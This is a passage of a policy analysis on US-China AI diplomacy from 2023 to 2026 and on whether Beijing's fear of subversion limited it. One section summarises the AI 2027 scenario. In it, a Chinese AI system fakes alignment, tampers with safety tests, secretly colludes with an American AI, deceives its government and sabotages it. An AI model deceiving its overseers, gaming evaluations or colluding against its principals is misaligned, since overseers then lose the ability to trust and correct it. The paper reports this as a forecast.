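The UN resolution of March 2024 is just as hard to explain. It calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. China co-sponsored the American text, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's own resolution, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, with the United States as a co-sponsor. Each government therefore had a reason to support the other's text. Xi was still citing China's resolution in 2026.

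By contrast, three of the texts that China declined had little to do with liberal values, and two of those were about military AI. The blueprint of September 2024 asked governments to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. China accepted that principle in a bilateral statement with the United States two months later, so it probably objected to something else in the blueprint or to the forum. In February 2026, China and the United States both stayed out of another declaration on military AI, produced at a further meeting in Spain. As leading military powers, they may simply want to avoid limits on how they use AI.

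### Sponsors, obligations and invitations

China supported the US-sponsored UN resolution on AI but not the US declaration on military AI, so American sponsorship alone does not explain its choices. The forum probably mattered more. China negotiated the resolution's wording with other UN members, and it has long argued that the UN should lead on AI. The military declaration was an American document that other governments could endorse, so joining it would have meant accepting American leadership in a sensitive field.

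Every text in the table that China signed or endorsed is non-binding, which explains much of what it accepted. Sheehan observes that the Bletchley Declaration created no new requirements, and that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about exclusion from international rule-making. Signing kept them involved in it. Beijing gives up little by promising to protect human rights when no court or inspector will check how it applies the promise to a chatbot.

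This explanation is incomplete because the texts China declined were not binding either. Its refusal to sign the Seoul ministers' statement is the most puzzling, since that statement dealt with many of the same dangers as the Bletchley Declaration of six months earlier. Unlike the declaration, however, it asked governments to work towards shared thresholds for when an AI model becomes too risky. Beijing may have been unwilling to let others help set limits for Chinese models.

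The Seoul summit also provides the strongest evidence that political language matters to China, though China's more likely grievance was its exclusion from a smaller group of countries, mostly rich democracies. Beijing has not confirmed either explanation. The day before the ministers' statement, that group's leaders issued a declaration that promised to "protect and promote democratic values". China may have disliked the phrase, but it had accepted nearly the same words in the G20, where it was a full member. The authorities also did not stop the Chinese AI company Zhipu from signing a separate set of safety commitments for companies that week, and they would probably have been more cautious if they were worried mainly about foreign political influence.

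Western governments also narrowed the cooperation at Bletchley. Britain invited China to the first day of the summit, when China's vice minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, told delegates that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. The main meeting on the second day was for a smaller group of governments and companies, which agreed on testing new models before release. China had no chance to accept or refuse that arrangement.

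The same problem makes the Council of Europe convention a poor test. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated the treaty with the European Union and eleven other countries, including the United States and Japan, but not China. Other countries can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if the existing parties agree to invite them. Beijing would very likely decline a binding treaty on AI and democracy, but its absence so far is not a refusal. Membership of the treaty and of China's new organization can also overlap, since Georgia has signed both the convention and the organization's founding agreement.

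The Paris and New Delhi texts make political wording look even less decisive in whether China signs. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement that explicitly mentioned human rights, while the United States and Britain declined. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. A year later, all three countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. In that text, "democratizing" AI meant giving more countries access to computing power and models, which was much the same thing Chinese diplomats had been requesting since 2023.

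Beijing's responses to these ten texts show how it reacts to liberal vocabulary, which is a little different from how it reacts to a stated hope of changing China. None of the texts presents AI cooperation as a way to liberalize the country. They set values for AI in all countries, in terms that each government can interpret for itself. Beijing would find it harder to accept an agreement that let foreign evaluators publish which political questions Chinese chatbots refuse to answer. The Party could not reinterpret that obligation as it does the word "democracy", and it would have reason to reject the agreement even if the sponsors never mentioned China's political system.

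## Government talks on AI between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the international AI texts, American leaders have talked directly about changing China's political system. In July 2020 the Secretary of State called for changing China. From November 2021 President Joe Biden assured Xi Jinping that he did not seek to do so, and in December 2025 Donald Trump's second administration said it did not want to impose democracy on other countries. If Beijing narrows its cooperation when American leaders openly hope for political change in China, official AI talks should have widened as Washington dropped those hopes.

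### Pompeo's speech

Mike Pompeo, Secretary of State in Trump's first administration, gave his speech on 23 July 2020 at Richard Nixon's presidential library in California. He argued that half a century of engagement had failed to produce the change in China that Nixon had wanted. He said free nations "must induce China to change" in more creative and assertive ways. He also said Washington should engage and empower the Chinese people, whom he called freedom-loving and completely distinct from the Communist Party.

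Party officials would have recognized this from Acheson's 1949 letter. Like Dulles, Pompeo expected change to come mainly from pressure. He did not present talks with Beijing as a way to liberalize China, and he dismissed the old policy as "blind engagement".

Beijing responded angrily. Hua Chunying, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, compared Pompeo to an ant trying to shake a tree, and in August state media published a long point-by-point rebuttal. On 3 September Xi said the Chinese people would never accept any attempt to set them against the Party, which many observers took as an answer to Pompeo. As Pompeo left office in January 2021, Beijing barred him and 27 other Americans from entering China or doing business there.

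Pompeo's 2020 speech had a much smaller effect on cooperation. A month later, Vice Premier Liu He told American negotiators that China would still carry out the trade agreement it had signed that January. Relations were getting worse, and Beijing closed the American consulate in Chengdu the day after the speech, but it said it did so because Washington had ordered the Chinese consulate in Houston to close just before Pompeo spoke. The speech could not have narrowed official AI talks, because the two governments held none in 2020.

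### What Biden told Xi

In November 2021, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told CNN that earlier administrations had been wrong to think American policy could fundamentally transform China's system, and that Biden did not aim to do so. Biden and Xi met by video about a week later. According to the Chinese government's published summary of the meeting, Biden said that the United States did not seek to change China's system.

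The White House readout of the same meeting omits this assurance but records that Biden raised China's conduct in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, and human rights more broadly. The two accounts differed in the same way a year later, when the presidents met in Bali. According to the Chinese account, Biden said the United States respected China's system and did not seek to change it, while the American account records that he again raised human rights.

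Beijing had not invented the assurance, since Secretary of State Antony Blinken had said publicly in May 2022 that the United States did not seek to transform China's political system. The White House may have left the assurance out of its readouts because opponents at home would have called it weak. Beijing had an incentive to publish it because doing so made it easier to hold Biden to the promise.

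Chinese officials tried to hold Biden to this assurance. They added it to a list of his commitments that they came to call the "five noes", and they regularly complained that his actions did not match his words. They had some grounds for this. Less than a month after first giving the assurance, Biden held a Summit for Democracy to which he invited Taiwan but not China. China's Foreign Ministry responded with a report on the failings of American democracy.

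By 2023 Xi's main public grievance had become that the West was holding back China's development. In March, five months after Washington restricted sales of AI chips, he told a group of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were practising all-round containment, encirclement and suppression. Biden's assurance did not cover China's development.

### The strategy of December 2025

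The Trump administration set out its foreign policy in its National Security Strategy of December 2025. It says it wants good relations and peaceful trade with other countries "without imposing on them democratic or other social change" at odds with their traditions. It also rejects as mistaken the 1990s belief that open markets would bring China into the "rules-based international order".

Unlike Biden's reassurance, this statement appeared in a public American document, so Beijing did not have to rely on its own account of a private conversation. But the statement was about the whole world and made no specific promise to China. The administration also said that it wanted American technology and standards to lead the world in fields such as AI. A Chinese official could conclude that Washington cared less than before about how the Party ruled but just as much about staying ahead.

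China's Foreign Ministry reacted mildly. It called for mutual respect and cooperation, promised to defend China's interests, and warned Washington about Taiwan. It announced no new cooperation in return.

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two years to the day (Washington time) after Biden's first assurance. In January 2024 Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, two researchers at Tsinghua University, proposed an agenda for the talks in a Chinese foreign affairs magazine. The Washington think tank CSIS later translated their article as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*.

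Wang and Zhu thought that military AI offered less room for agreement than crime, terrorism and the effects of AI on society. They noted that Washington had dropped a clause on human control of nuclear launches from its own declaration on military AI, and took this as a sign that arms control was too hard for now. They considered the idea that AI might exterminate humanity partly romantic science fiction, but still wanted the two governments to respond to public worry about losing control of AI. They suggested that China's Global AI Governance Initiative could be the starting point for a joint text on principles.

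Wang and Zhu listed several "functional" areas for cooperation. The two governments could compare how they regulate AI at home and how they identify AI-generated video and text, work together against criminals and terrorists, and avoid misusing export controls. This is close to the language of Mitrany and Haas, but Wang and Zhu did not suggest that cooperation would spread to politics. They mentioned political stability only in the item on crime and terrorism, where they treated it as something both countries want to protect, and therefore as a reason to talk.

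The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a Chinese team that included officials responsible for science, industry and internet regulation. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate export controls and did not expect a joint statement.

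The talks were held in private, and both governments summarized them the next day. Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokeswoman, said that the United States had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China). The Chinese Foreign Ministry said that China had taken a stern position on American "restrictions and pressure". SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China* reports both summaries and notes that Watson did not specify the misuse.

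She could have meant hacking or disinformation abroad, or the surveillance of Chinese citizens, which would have brought China's domestic politics into the talks. If the American delegates did raise surveillance, they gave Beijing an obvious reason to accuse them of interference. Beijing publicly complained about technology restrictions instead.

Neither side announced an agreement beyond recognizing that AI brings risks as well as opportunities. Helen Toner, an AI policy analyst at Georgetown University, said at the time that the real test was whether the talks continued. The two governments discussed a second round that year but never held one.

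### Lima, November 2024

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima on 16 November 2024. Xi named four red lines that the United States must not cross: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. The second and third are about how the Party governs. Biden had been assuring Xi for three years that the United States did not seek to change China's system, and according to the Chinese readout he did so again in Lima. Xi evidently did not consider the subject closed.

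At the same meeting, the presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two governments' most concrete result on AI so far, and it concerned a subject that Wang and Zhu had expected to be too difficult. So Xi could state his political fears openly and still let AI cooperation widen on the same day. But he gave up little by agreeing, because the agreement involved no inspections, neither country was proposing to let a machine launch its missiles, and Biden had two months left in office.

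Xi set his red lines for the relationship as a whole and did not present them as conditions for talks on AI. American negotiators can still use them to see where an AI agreement could fail. A proposal to discuss censorship by chatbots would cross at least one of them, and a complaint about chip exports would concern a different one, the right to development.

### Talks that did not happen

More than two years passed between Geneva and the next official dialogue on AI. Washington did not demand political change in China during that time. Biden repeated his assurance until he left office, and Trump showed little interest in promoting democracy in China after he returned in January 2025. If the claim were true in its simplest form, this should have been a good period for AI talks.

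Trade tensions explain much of the silence. In April 2025 both countries raised tariffs above 100 per cent, and China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, they agreed to ease these measures. According to the Chinese readout, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation. The National Security Strategy appeared five weeks later, so it cannot have prompted his remark.

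### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The clearest results were economic, including a joint board to manage trade and another for investment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the May and September meetings. The formal arrangements for that communication date from September.

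The talks resumed as part of trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just held their first dialogue on AI in New York, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, but senior economic officials from both countries were now in charge, and they were also negotiating tariffs.

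This choice could have suited a Party worried about political interference, because finance ministers rarely raise the subject of dissidents. A simpler explanation is that the trade teams were meeting regularly and getting results. China's Foreign Ministry seems to have lost its leading role. When a Bloomberg reporter asked it on 8 October when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, it told him to ask the department in charge.

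After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments published nearly identical sentences saying they would set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, and the Chinese one calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

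Neither text sets an agenda, lists participants or defines an incident. It is therefore unclear whether a company would have to report a model that escaped its controls, or only an attack that had already crossed a border. Both texts are short and leave out values. The American sentence does not mention human rights, and the Chinese sentence does not mention sovereignty or social systems.

Trump set the clearest limit on the depth of cooperation. He told reporters that the United States was leading by at least a year, that he was "not looking to open it up", and that the country would not put on the brakes, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A leader protecting a technological advantage would say this to any rival, whatever its political system.

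### What to put on the agenda

On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors that China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to develop and manage AI together. He wanted the two countries to go beyond preventing risks and discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Earlier that month Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account that belongs to the state broadcaster CCTV and often signals official thinking, suggested a narrower topic for November. It proposed standards for classifying AI risks and grading their severity, according to Singapore's *Lianhe Zaobao*.

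The seemingly technical task of grading risks could lead back to politics, because China's own testing standard begins its list of risks with violations of core socialist values. American negotiators would not accept that category, and the Chinese side would not want the Americans to rate China's censorship. The two governments could avoid the problem by grading only dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

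Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). If he meant political systems, he was accepting China's as a given. He also told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences over AI, and said they would keep competing.

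The two governments had announced nothing in Geneva that went as far as pre-release testing. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri made a similar suggestion to Chinese readers in the business magazine *Caixin* on 24 November, arguing that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Rival governments can discuss testing more easily than it first appears, because they can share methods without revealing how well their own best models perform.

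### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, their third meeting of the year. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which The Straits Times says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

In the official Chinese account, relayed by Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI always stays under human control. He mentioned AI after cooperation on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud, which are practical problems the two governments can work on without discussing ideology.

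The day after the meeting, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The agreement would extend the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to large military operations in general.

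So far, this claim rests only on one American official's description of a conversation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI but not armed forces. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, adds that Washington has not explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might have to approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole.

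On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, but its readout of the summit does not mention chips. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in the Straits Times, said the omission did not surprise him because Beijing wanted to emphasize the general direction of the relationship. Bessent said that a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy, which had just led Nvidia's chief executive to resign, did not come up at the meeting. In 1999, accusations of spying had ended exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories.

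Trump also used the APEC summit to reject "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That opposition, rather than a disagreement about democracy, meant Wang Yi had little chance of winning US support for the global rules he hoped to write.

The leaders had promised a dialogue in November, and Taiwan's *United Daily News* reported that both sides had settled on 27 November and were preparing the meeting through the trade channel. It is unclear whether the officials met that day or what they decided. The scope of the incident channel was still undefined after Shenzhen. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026).

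### What Chinese speakers complained about

In their public statements about the talks and the wider AI rivalry, Chinese officials and scholars mostly complained that the United States was holding China back. In January 2024, Wang and Zhu objected to the misuse of export controls. After the Geneva talks, the Foreign Ministry objected to "restrictions and pressure". Xiao Qian made a similar complaint in his remark about sanctions and the unofficial talks.

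Four more complaints came within a week in November 2026. On the 12th a *China Daily* editorial accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. The next day Wang Yi warned against politicizing technology and treating too much of it as a security matter. On the 16th a reporter asked Mao Ning, the spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry, about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups. On the 17th Beijing protested against the new chip rules.

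The seven speakers complained about restrictions, exclusion or the politicization of technology. None accused the United States of using AI talks to subvert the Party or cited peaceful evolution as a reason to limit the talks. Xi's red lines in Lima come closest to such a complaint, but he listed China's right to development alongside its political system.

The tally is rough, and more than half of it comes from a single week when Washington was tightening its chip rules, so those rules were bound to dominate. Public statements also favour complaints about containment, which win sympathy from other developing countries. An official who feared that American experts might influence young Chinese researchers would be more likely to write this in an internal memo, or leave those researchers off the guest list, than to say so in public. The statements are therefore better evidence of what Beijing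 wants Washington to change than of all its worries.

Mao Ning's phrase about ideological lines echoes the Global AI Governance Initiative. As in the Initiative, the phrase was about access, because the question concerned supply chains that excluded China.

Wang Yi's remarks of 13 November are harder to interpret. He was speaking to Americans who had come to Beijing for a dialogue between the two countries' political parties. According to *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report by Vietnam's state radio, VOV, he told them that China was not the United States and would not become another one. Chinese diplomats often use such phrases to promise that China will not try to dominate the world, and he may have meant that. He may also have been telling the Americans not to expect China to adopt their system.

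In the same remarks, the Chinese foreign minister asked for more exchanges between the two countries' young people and students. The Party has long regarded foreign influence on the young as a danger. A minister preoccupied with that danger would be unlikely to ask for more student exchanges, though his government would still decide who took part and what they did.

Some Chinese caution is unrelated to American intentions towards the Party. In early December 2026, leading Chinese AI experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls by the heads of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, as putting development above everything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits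 or change their own goals.

Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with their own interests decide how fast AI develops. He compared AI to civil aviation, where governments enforce safety standards and require companies to report accidents without stopping innovation. The experts still favoured working with the United States on safety. On this evidence, a proposal to exchange incident reports would find support in China, but one for a joint pause would meet resistance on economic grounds.

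### Did the talks widen as the hope receded?

The scope of the talks widened modestly between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 the two governments exchanged views in Geneva and agreed on one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. In 2026 they agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel, and planned to compare testing methods. By Bessent's account, they also extended the commitment on human control to major military operations. Meanwhile, Washington moved from Pompeo's call for change in China to a strategy that rejected that goal.

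The dates only partly fit the idea that Chinese fear of "peaceful evolution" held back talks on AI. Washington turned most sharply away from trying to change China's system in 2021, but Beijing did not join official talks until two and a half years later. Much of that delay was because few governments worried about advanced AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But the talks then lapsed for more than two years under two American presidents who both disclaimed any wish to change China's system, so fear of an American plan to liberalize the country probably did not keep the officials apart in that period.

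Other changes explain the revival at least as well. AI had become much more capable. At the Hong Kong forum, Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua, said that AI systems had already begun helping to build their successors. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* notes that the September agreement followed weeks of growing calls in the United States for stricter regulation. In November, Bessent complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Both governments had more accidents and attacks to worry about than in 2024, so an incident channel was more useful to them.

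The leaders' relationship mattered too. Trump and Xi had a trade truce to protect and met three times in seven months, so their officials needed results to announce. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That support could end when either man leaves power. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions, so that presidents no longer have to settle every dispute.

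Export controls were the exception among these factors, because they changed in a way that could have hindered the talks. Most Chinese complaints were about them, and Washington tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing protested but continued the AI talks. What a government complains about most is evidently a poor guide to what will make it leave talks. This also weakens the inference that Beijing's silence about subversion proves it is unconcerned.

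The limits on the talks are weak evidence that Chinese fear of "peaceful evolution" shaped them. Beijing has so far dealt only with officials, in private, and has published very short summaries, as a Party worried about subversion would want. But Washington published equally short texts, withheld as much technical detail, and did not ask to include human rights groups or independent researchers, so Beijing had nothing political to reject. Distinguishing fear of subversion from a wish to protect secrets would require an American request that threatened the Party's control without exposing any secrets, such as letting independent groups from both countries attend.

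The two governments have never held AI talks while Washington openly sought to change China's system, so the most important comparison is also missing. The closest substitute is the summer of 2020, when Beijing denounced Pompeo but kept its trade agreement with the United States. Biden's assurance may have made it easier for Xi to agree to the first talks in 2023, since officials who favoured them could point to a promise from the American president. But in Lima, Xi warned Biden against challenging China's system and made an agreement on AI with him at the same meeting, which suggests that he did not depend on the assurance.

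## Western AI writers who predict or hope for political change in China

While Washington was giving up talk of changing China's political system, some people who build advanced AI or write about its future began to predict or hope for such a change. Several of them also want an AI agreement with Beijing, so a Chinese official wondering about the motives for an American proposal might read their work.

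These writers express three hopes that are easy to confuse. One is that talks with China will liberalize it, which is the aim the Party fears. Another is that AI itself will liberalize China, for example by getting past the censors, even if the two governments never meet. The third is only that the United States will stay ahead of China in AI, whoever governs China.

### AI as a help to dissidents

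Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay on what could go well if AI became extremely capable. Most of it is about disease, poverty and economic growth, but in one part he openly hopes that democracy will spread.

Amodei did not expect this to happen by itself. Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, quotes him as seeing no strong reason to believe that AI naturally favours democracy, because autocrats can use it too. He therefore wanted democracies to form a coalition, keep the best chips from their adversaries and use AI to become militarily superior. The coalition would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported its "strategy to promote democracy". Its worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually do better by giving up the contest and taking the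 same bargain.

Amodei hoped that AI would spread information inside autocracies that their governments wanted to hide. He imagined everyone having an AI version of Srđa Popović in their pocket, which dictators could not block. Popović was a leader of Otpor, the Serbian youth movement that helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000. Otpor veterans later trained activists in Georgia and Ukraine before the colour revolutions there. A Chinese security official who knew this history would have good reason to be alarmed.

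But Amodei placed no hope in talks. He noted that American policymakers had once expected free trade to liberalize China, and that this "very much didn't happen". Under the bargain he proposed, China would have to change its behaviour to get the benefits, which makes it closer to Clinton's human rights conditions of 1993 than to Clinton's hopes for trade in 2000.

Corr, a political scientist, welcomed Amodei's essay as a new strategy for democratizing China peacefully. He also thought democracies could offer AI's benefits in exchange for political reforms there, even before anyone had defeated the censors. The passages he quotes don't go that far, so his account makes Amodei's plans for China seem more definite than they were.

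Amodei had become more worried by January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that month, he ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize or entrench power, ahead of democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. He feared that AI would remove this limit, and that this might happen by default in China.

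As one remedy, he wanted democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which is much closer to subversion than anything in the earlier essay. He also said he supported Chinese dissidents. He then described, without quite adopting, a stronger view that people may be unable to accept autocracy once very powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution.

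Amodei, who called himself a sceptic about most international cooperation on AI, had correspondingly modest hopes for it. He saw some chance of an agreement on biological weapons, because dictatorships do not want bioterrorist attacks either. He also wanted an international taboo on using powerful AI for mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and would treat some of these uses as crimes against humanity. The Party could sign an agreement on bioweapons without changing how it governs, but to observe the taboo it would have to give up ways of controlling its population. Amodei doubts Beijing, which presumably has doubts about him too, so both have reason to favour the same narrow agenda.

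### A treaty that ends in a coup

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) connects an AI agreement with the fall of the Party. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. The scenario describes month by month how AI might develop, and it has two endings. In one, the race between companies and countries continues and AI destroys humanity. The other, called the slowdown ending, is meant to show a more hopeful outcome.

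In the slowdown ending, American officials suspect that China's most advanced system, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to share its makers' goals. At a summit in June 2028, they offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run American-designed tests themselves but find nothing wrong, possibly because DeepCent-2 has tampered with the tests.

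A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly admits to the leading American system, Safer-4, that it does not care about China at all. The two systems divide up the resources of outer space. DeepCent-2 is willing to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources.

They also draft what appears to be a generous arms control treaty for the two governments to sign. Both countries will replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed system, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, and each will check that the other complies. This arrangement also enforces the secret bargain. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty, while Safer-4 tells the White House everything.

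Around 2030, large protests for democracy break out in China. The Party tries to suppress them, but its AI systems sabotage the effort. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, and elections follow. Countries then join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but that the United States plainly controls.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this is a forecast, not a recommendation, and that they do not endorse many of the actions in it. They use the coup to warn Americans that the small committee that controls Safer-4 in the story could end democracy in the United States by equally non-violent methods. Still, they call this ending, in which the Party falls, their best guess at how humanity might successfully muddle through.

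In the scenario, the treaty's hardware and software, which Party leaders thought they understood, destroy the Party. Nobody in it hopes that contact will gradually change Chinese minds. Someone in Beijing who took this seriously would object to jointly designed chips and to American tests of Chinese models, and would want to know exactly what any verification device could do. He would not worry much about conferences or visiting students. A government worried only about spies would make the same objections, so outsiders would struggle to identify this fear from the objections alone.

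### Keeping a lead

Anthropic's *2028* appeared on 14 May 2026, the month Trump visited Beijing. It describes two possible futures for the competition between the United States and China. In the one Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. That would require tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which here means training one model on large quantities of another's answers to copy its abilities.

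The paper discusses China's political system at length. It describes surveillance in Xinjiang and argues that democratically elected governments should be the ones to shape the rules for AI, but it does not call for a new government in China. Anthropic professes deep respect for the Chinese people and hopes for peaceful relations. It also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, which it expects to go best when the United States has a large lead. In its preferred future, that lead gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI, trade and strategic competition.

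Anthropic's position differs from ordinary national rivalry because its main argument for an American lead in AI is an objection to advanced AI in the hands of any powerful authoritarian government. If China became a democracy, that argument would no longer apply, though an American who cared only about national power would still want the lead. Beijing may not find this distinction very comforting, because it means the Party's system is the reason for denying China the chips, even if nobody is trying to overthrow that system.

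Amodei's 2026 essays are similar. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his June essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential", treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that use supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He opened by writing that AI could bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom", but did not name a country. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the plan would first place outside evaluators inside AI companies, then have laboratories in democracies coordinate with each other, and eventually lead to some international coordination that included China. Amodei also wanted stricter chip controls on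 China in the meantime, but he did not make democracy a condition of its participation.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, thinks the strategy of winning through a democratic alliance is a mistake. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he notes that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call this strategy an "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". He does not name these people, so it is hard to know how common such talk is, but he published the remark where Chinese readers could find it.

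### Deals that would leave the Party in power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He agreed with Amodei that democracies had to win, and he was at least as alarmed by the idea of a dictator with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But once America was clearly winning, he wanted it to offer China a deal. Washington would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the technology's peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

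This promise directly addresses the Party's fear of subversion, and Aschenbrenner is unusual in making it part of the deal. But Beijing would be relying on the promise just when America had become strong enough to break it. The offer also gives China no reason to cooperate earlier, while the race is still close.

In 2026, Kokotajlo and his team proposed a different kind of deal in "AI 2040: Plan A", which, unlike the slowdown ending, describes what they think governments should do. The United States and China would ban the runaway progress that could follow once AI systems automate AI research, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 rather than within a few years. The plan does not require political change in China. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check what those companies were doing. The team gives something like this a 5 to 20 per cent chance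 of happening.

Kokotajlo's team proposes physical safeguards so that the deal doesn't depend on trust. Each side could hold a switch to disable the other's new data centres. Alternatively, China could build its centres in Canada and the United States could build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each side could then destroy the other's centres without killing anyone or starting a world war. This gives Beijing a better guarantee than Aschenbrenner's promise. But Kokotajlo had also been the lead author of a description of a US–China chip treaty that secretly doomed the Party, so China would probably distrust the switches and have its engineers inspect them closely.

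Beijing could also see part of Plan A as interference. The plan would have AI companies publish how they train their models, partly so that the public can see which values the companies are building in. For a Chinese company, that might mean publishing how it teaches a model to satisfy the censors. Kokotajlo's reason for the rule has nothing to do with China, since he worries about hidden bias in American models too.

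None of these writers expects AI talks to liberalize China. Amodei hopes that AI itself will help liberalize it, and he thinks the older hope that trade would do so failed. In *AI 2027*, AI systems topple the Party by deceiving it. Aschenbrenner and Plan A would leave the Party in power. The best-known texts don't express the hope that talks will liberalize China, which would most directly confirm Beijing's suspicion of them, though some supporters of cooperation may express it elsewhere.

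### What Chinese readers saw of *AI 2027*

The scenario spread quickly in China. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a blog post from April 2025, analyses nine Chinese-language items, mostly from 4 to 7 April, just after the scenario was published. They were found by searching news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and by using an AI research tool. The post closely examines what each item kept and left out. This method suits a first look, but such a small, early sample cannot show what most Chinese readers later learned.

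The authors found that many of the items omitted China altogether. The most prominent was an article giving a timeline of the scenario with every Chinese element removed. It appeared on Sina Finance, a large financial site, and The Paper, a state-supervised Shanghai news outlet. An uploader on the video site Bilibili posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with two of the scenario's authors, stopping before the part about the race with China. Another Bilibili video covered most of the early events involving China but skipped the protests of 2030.

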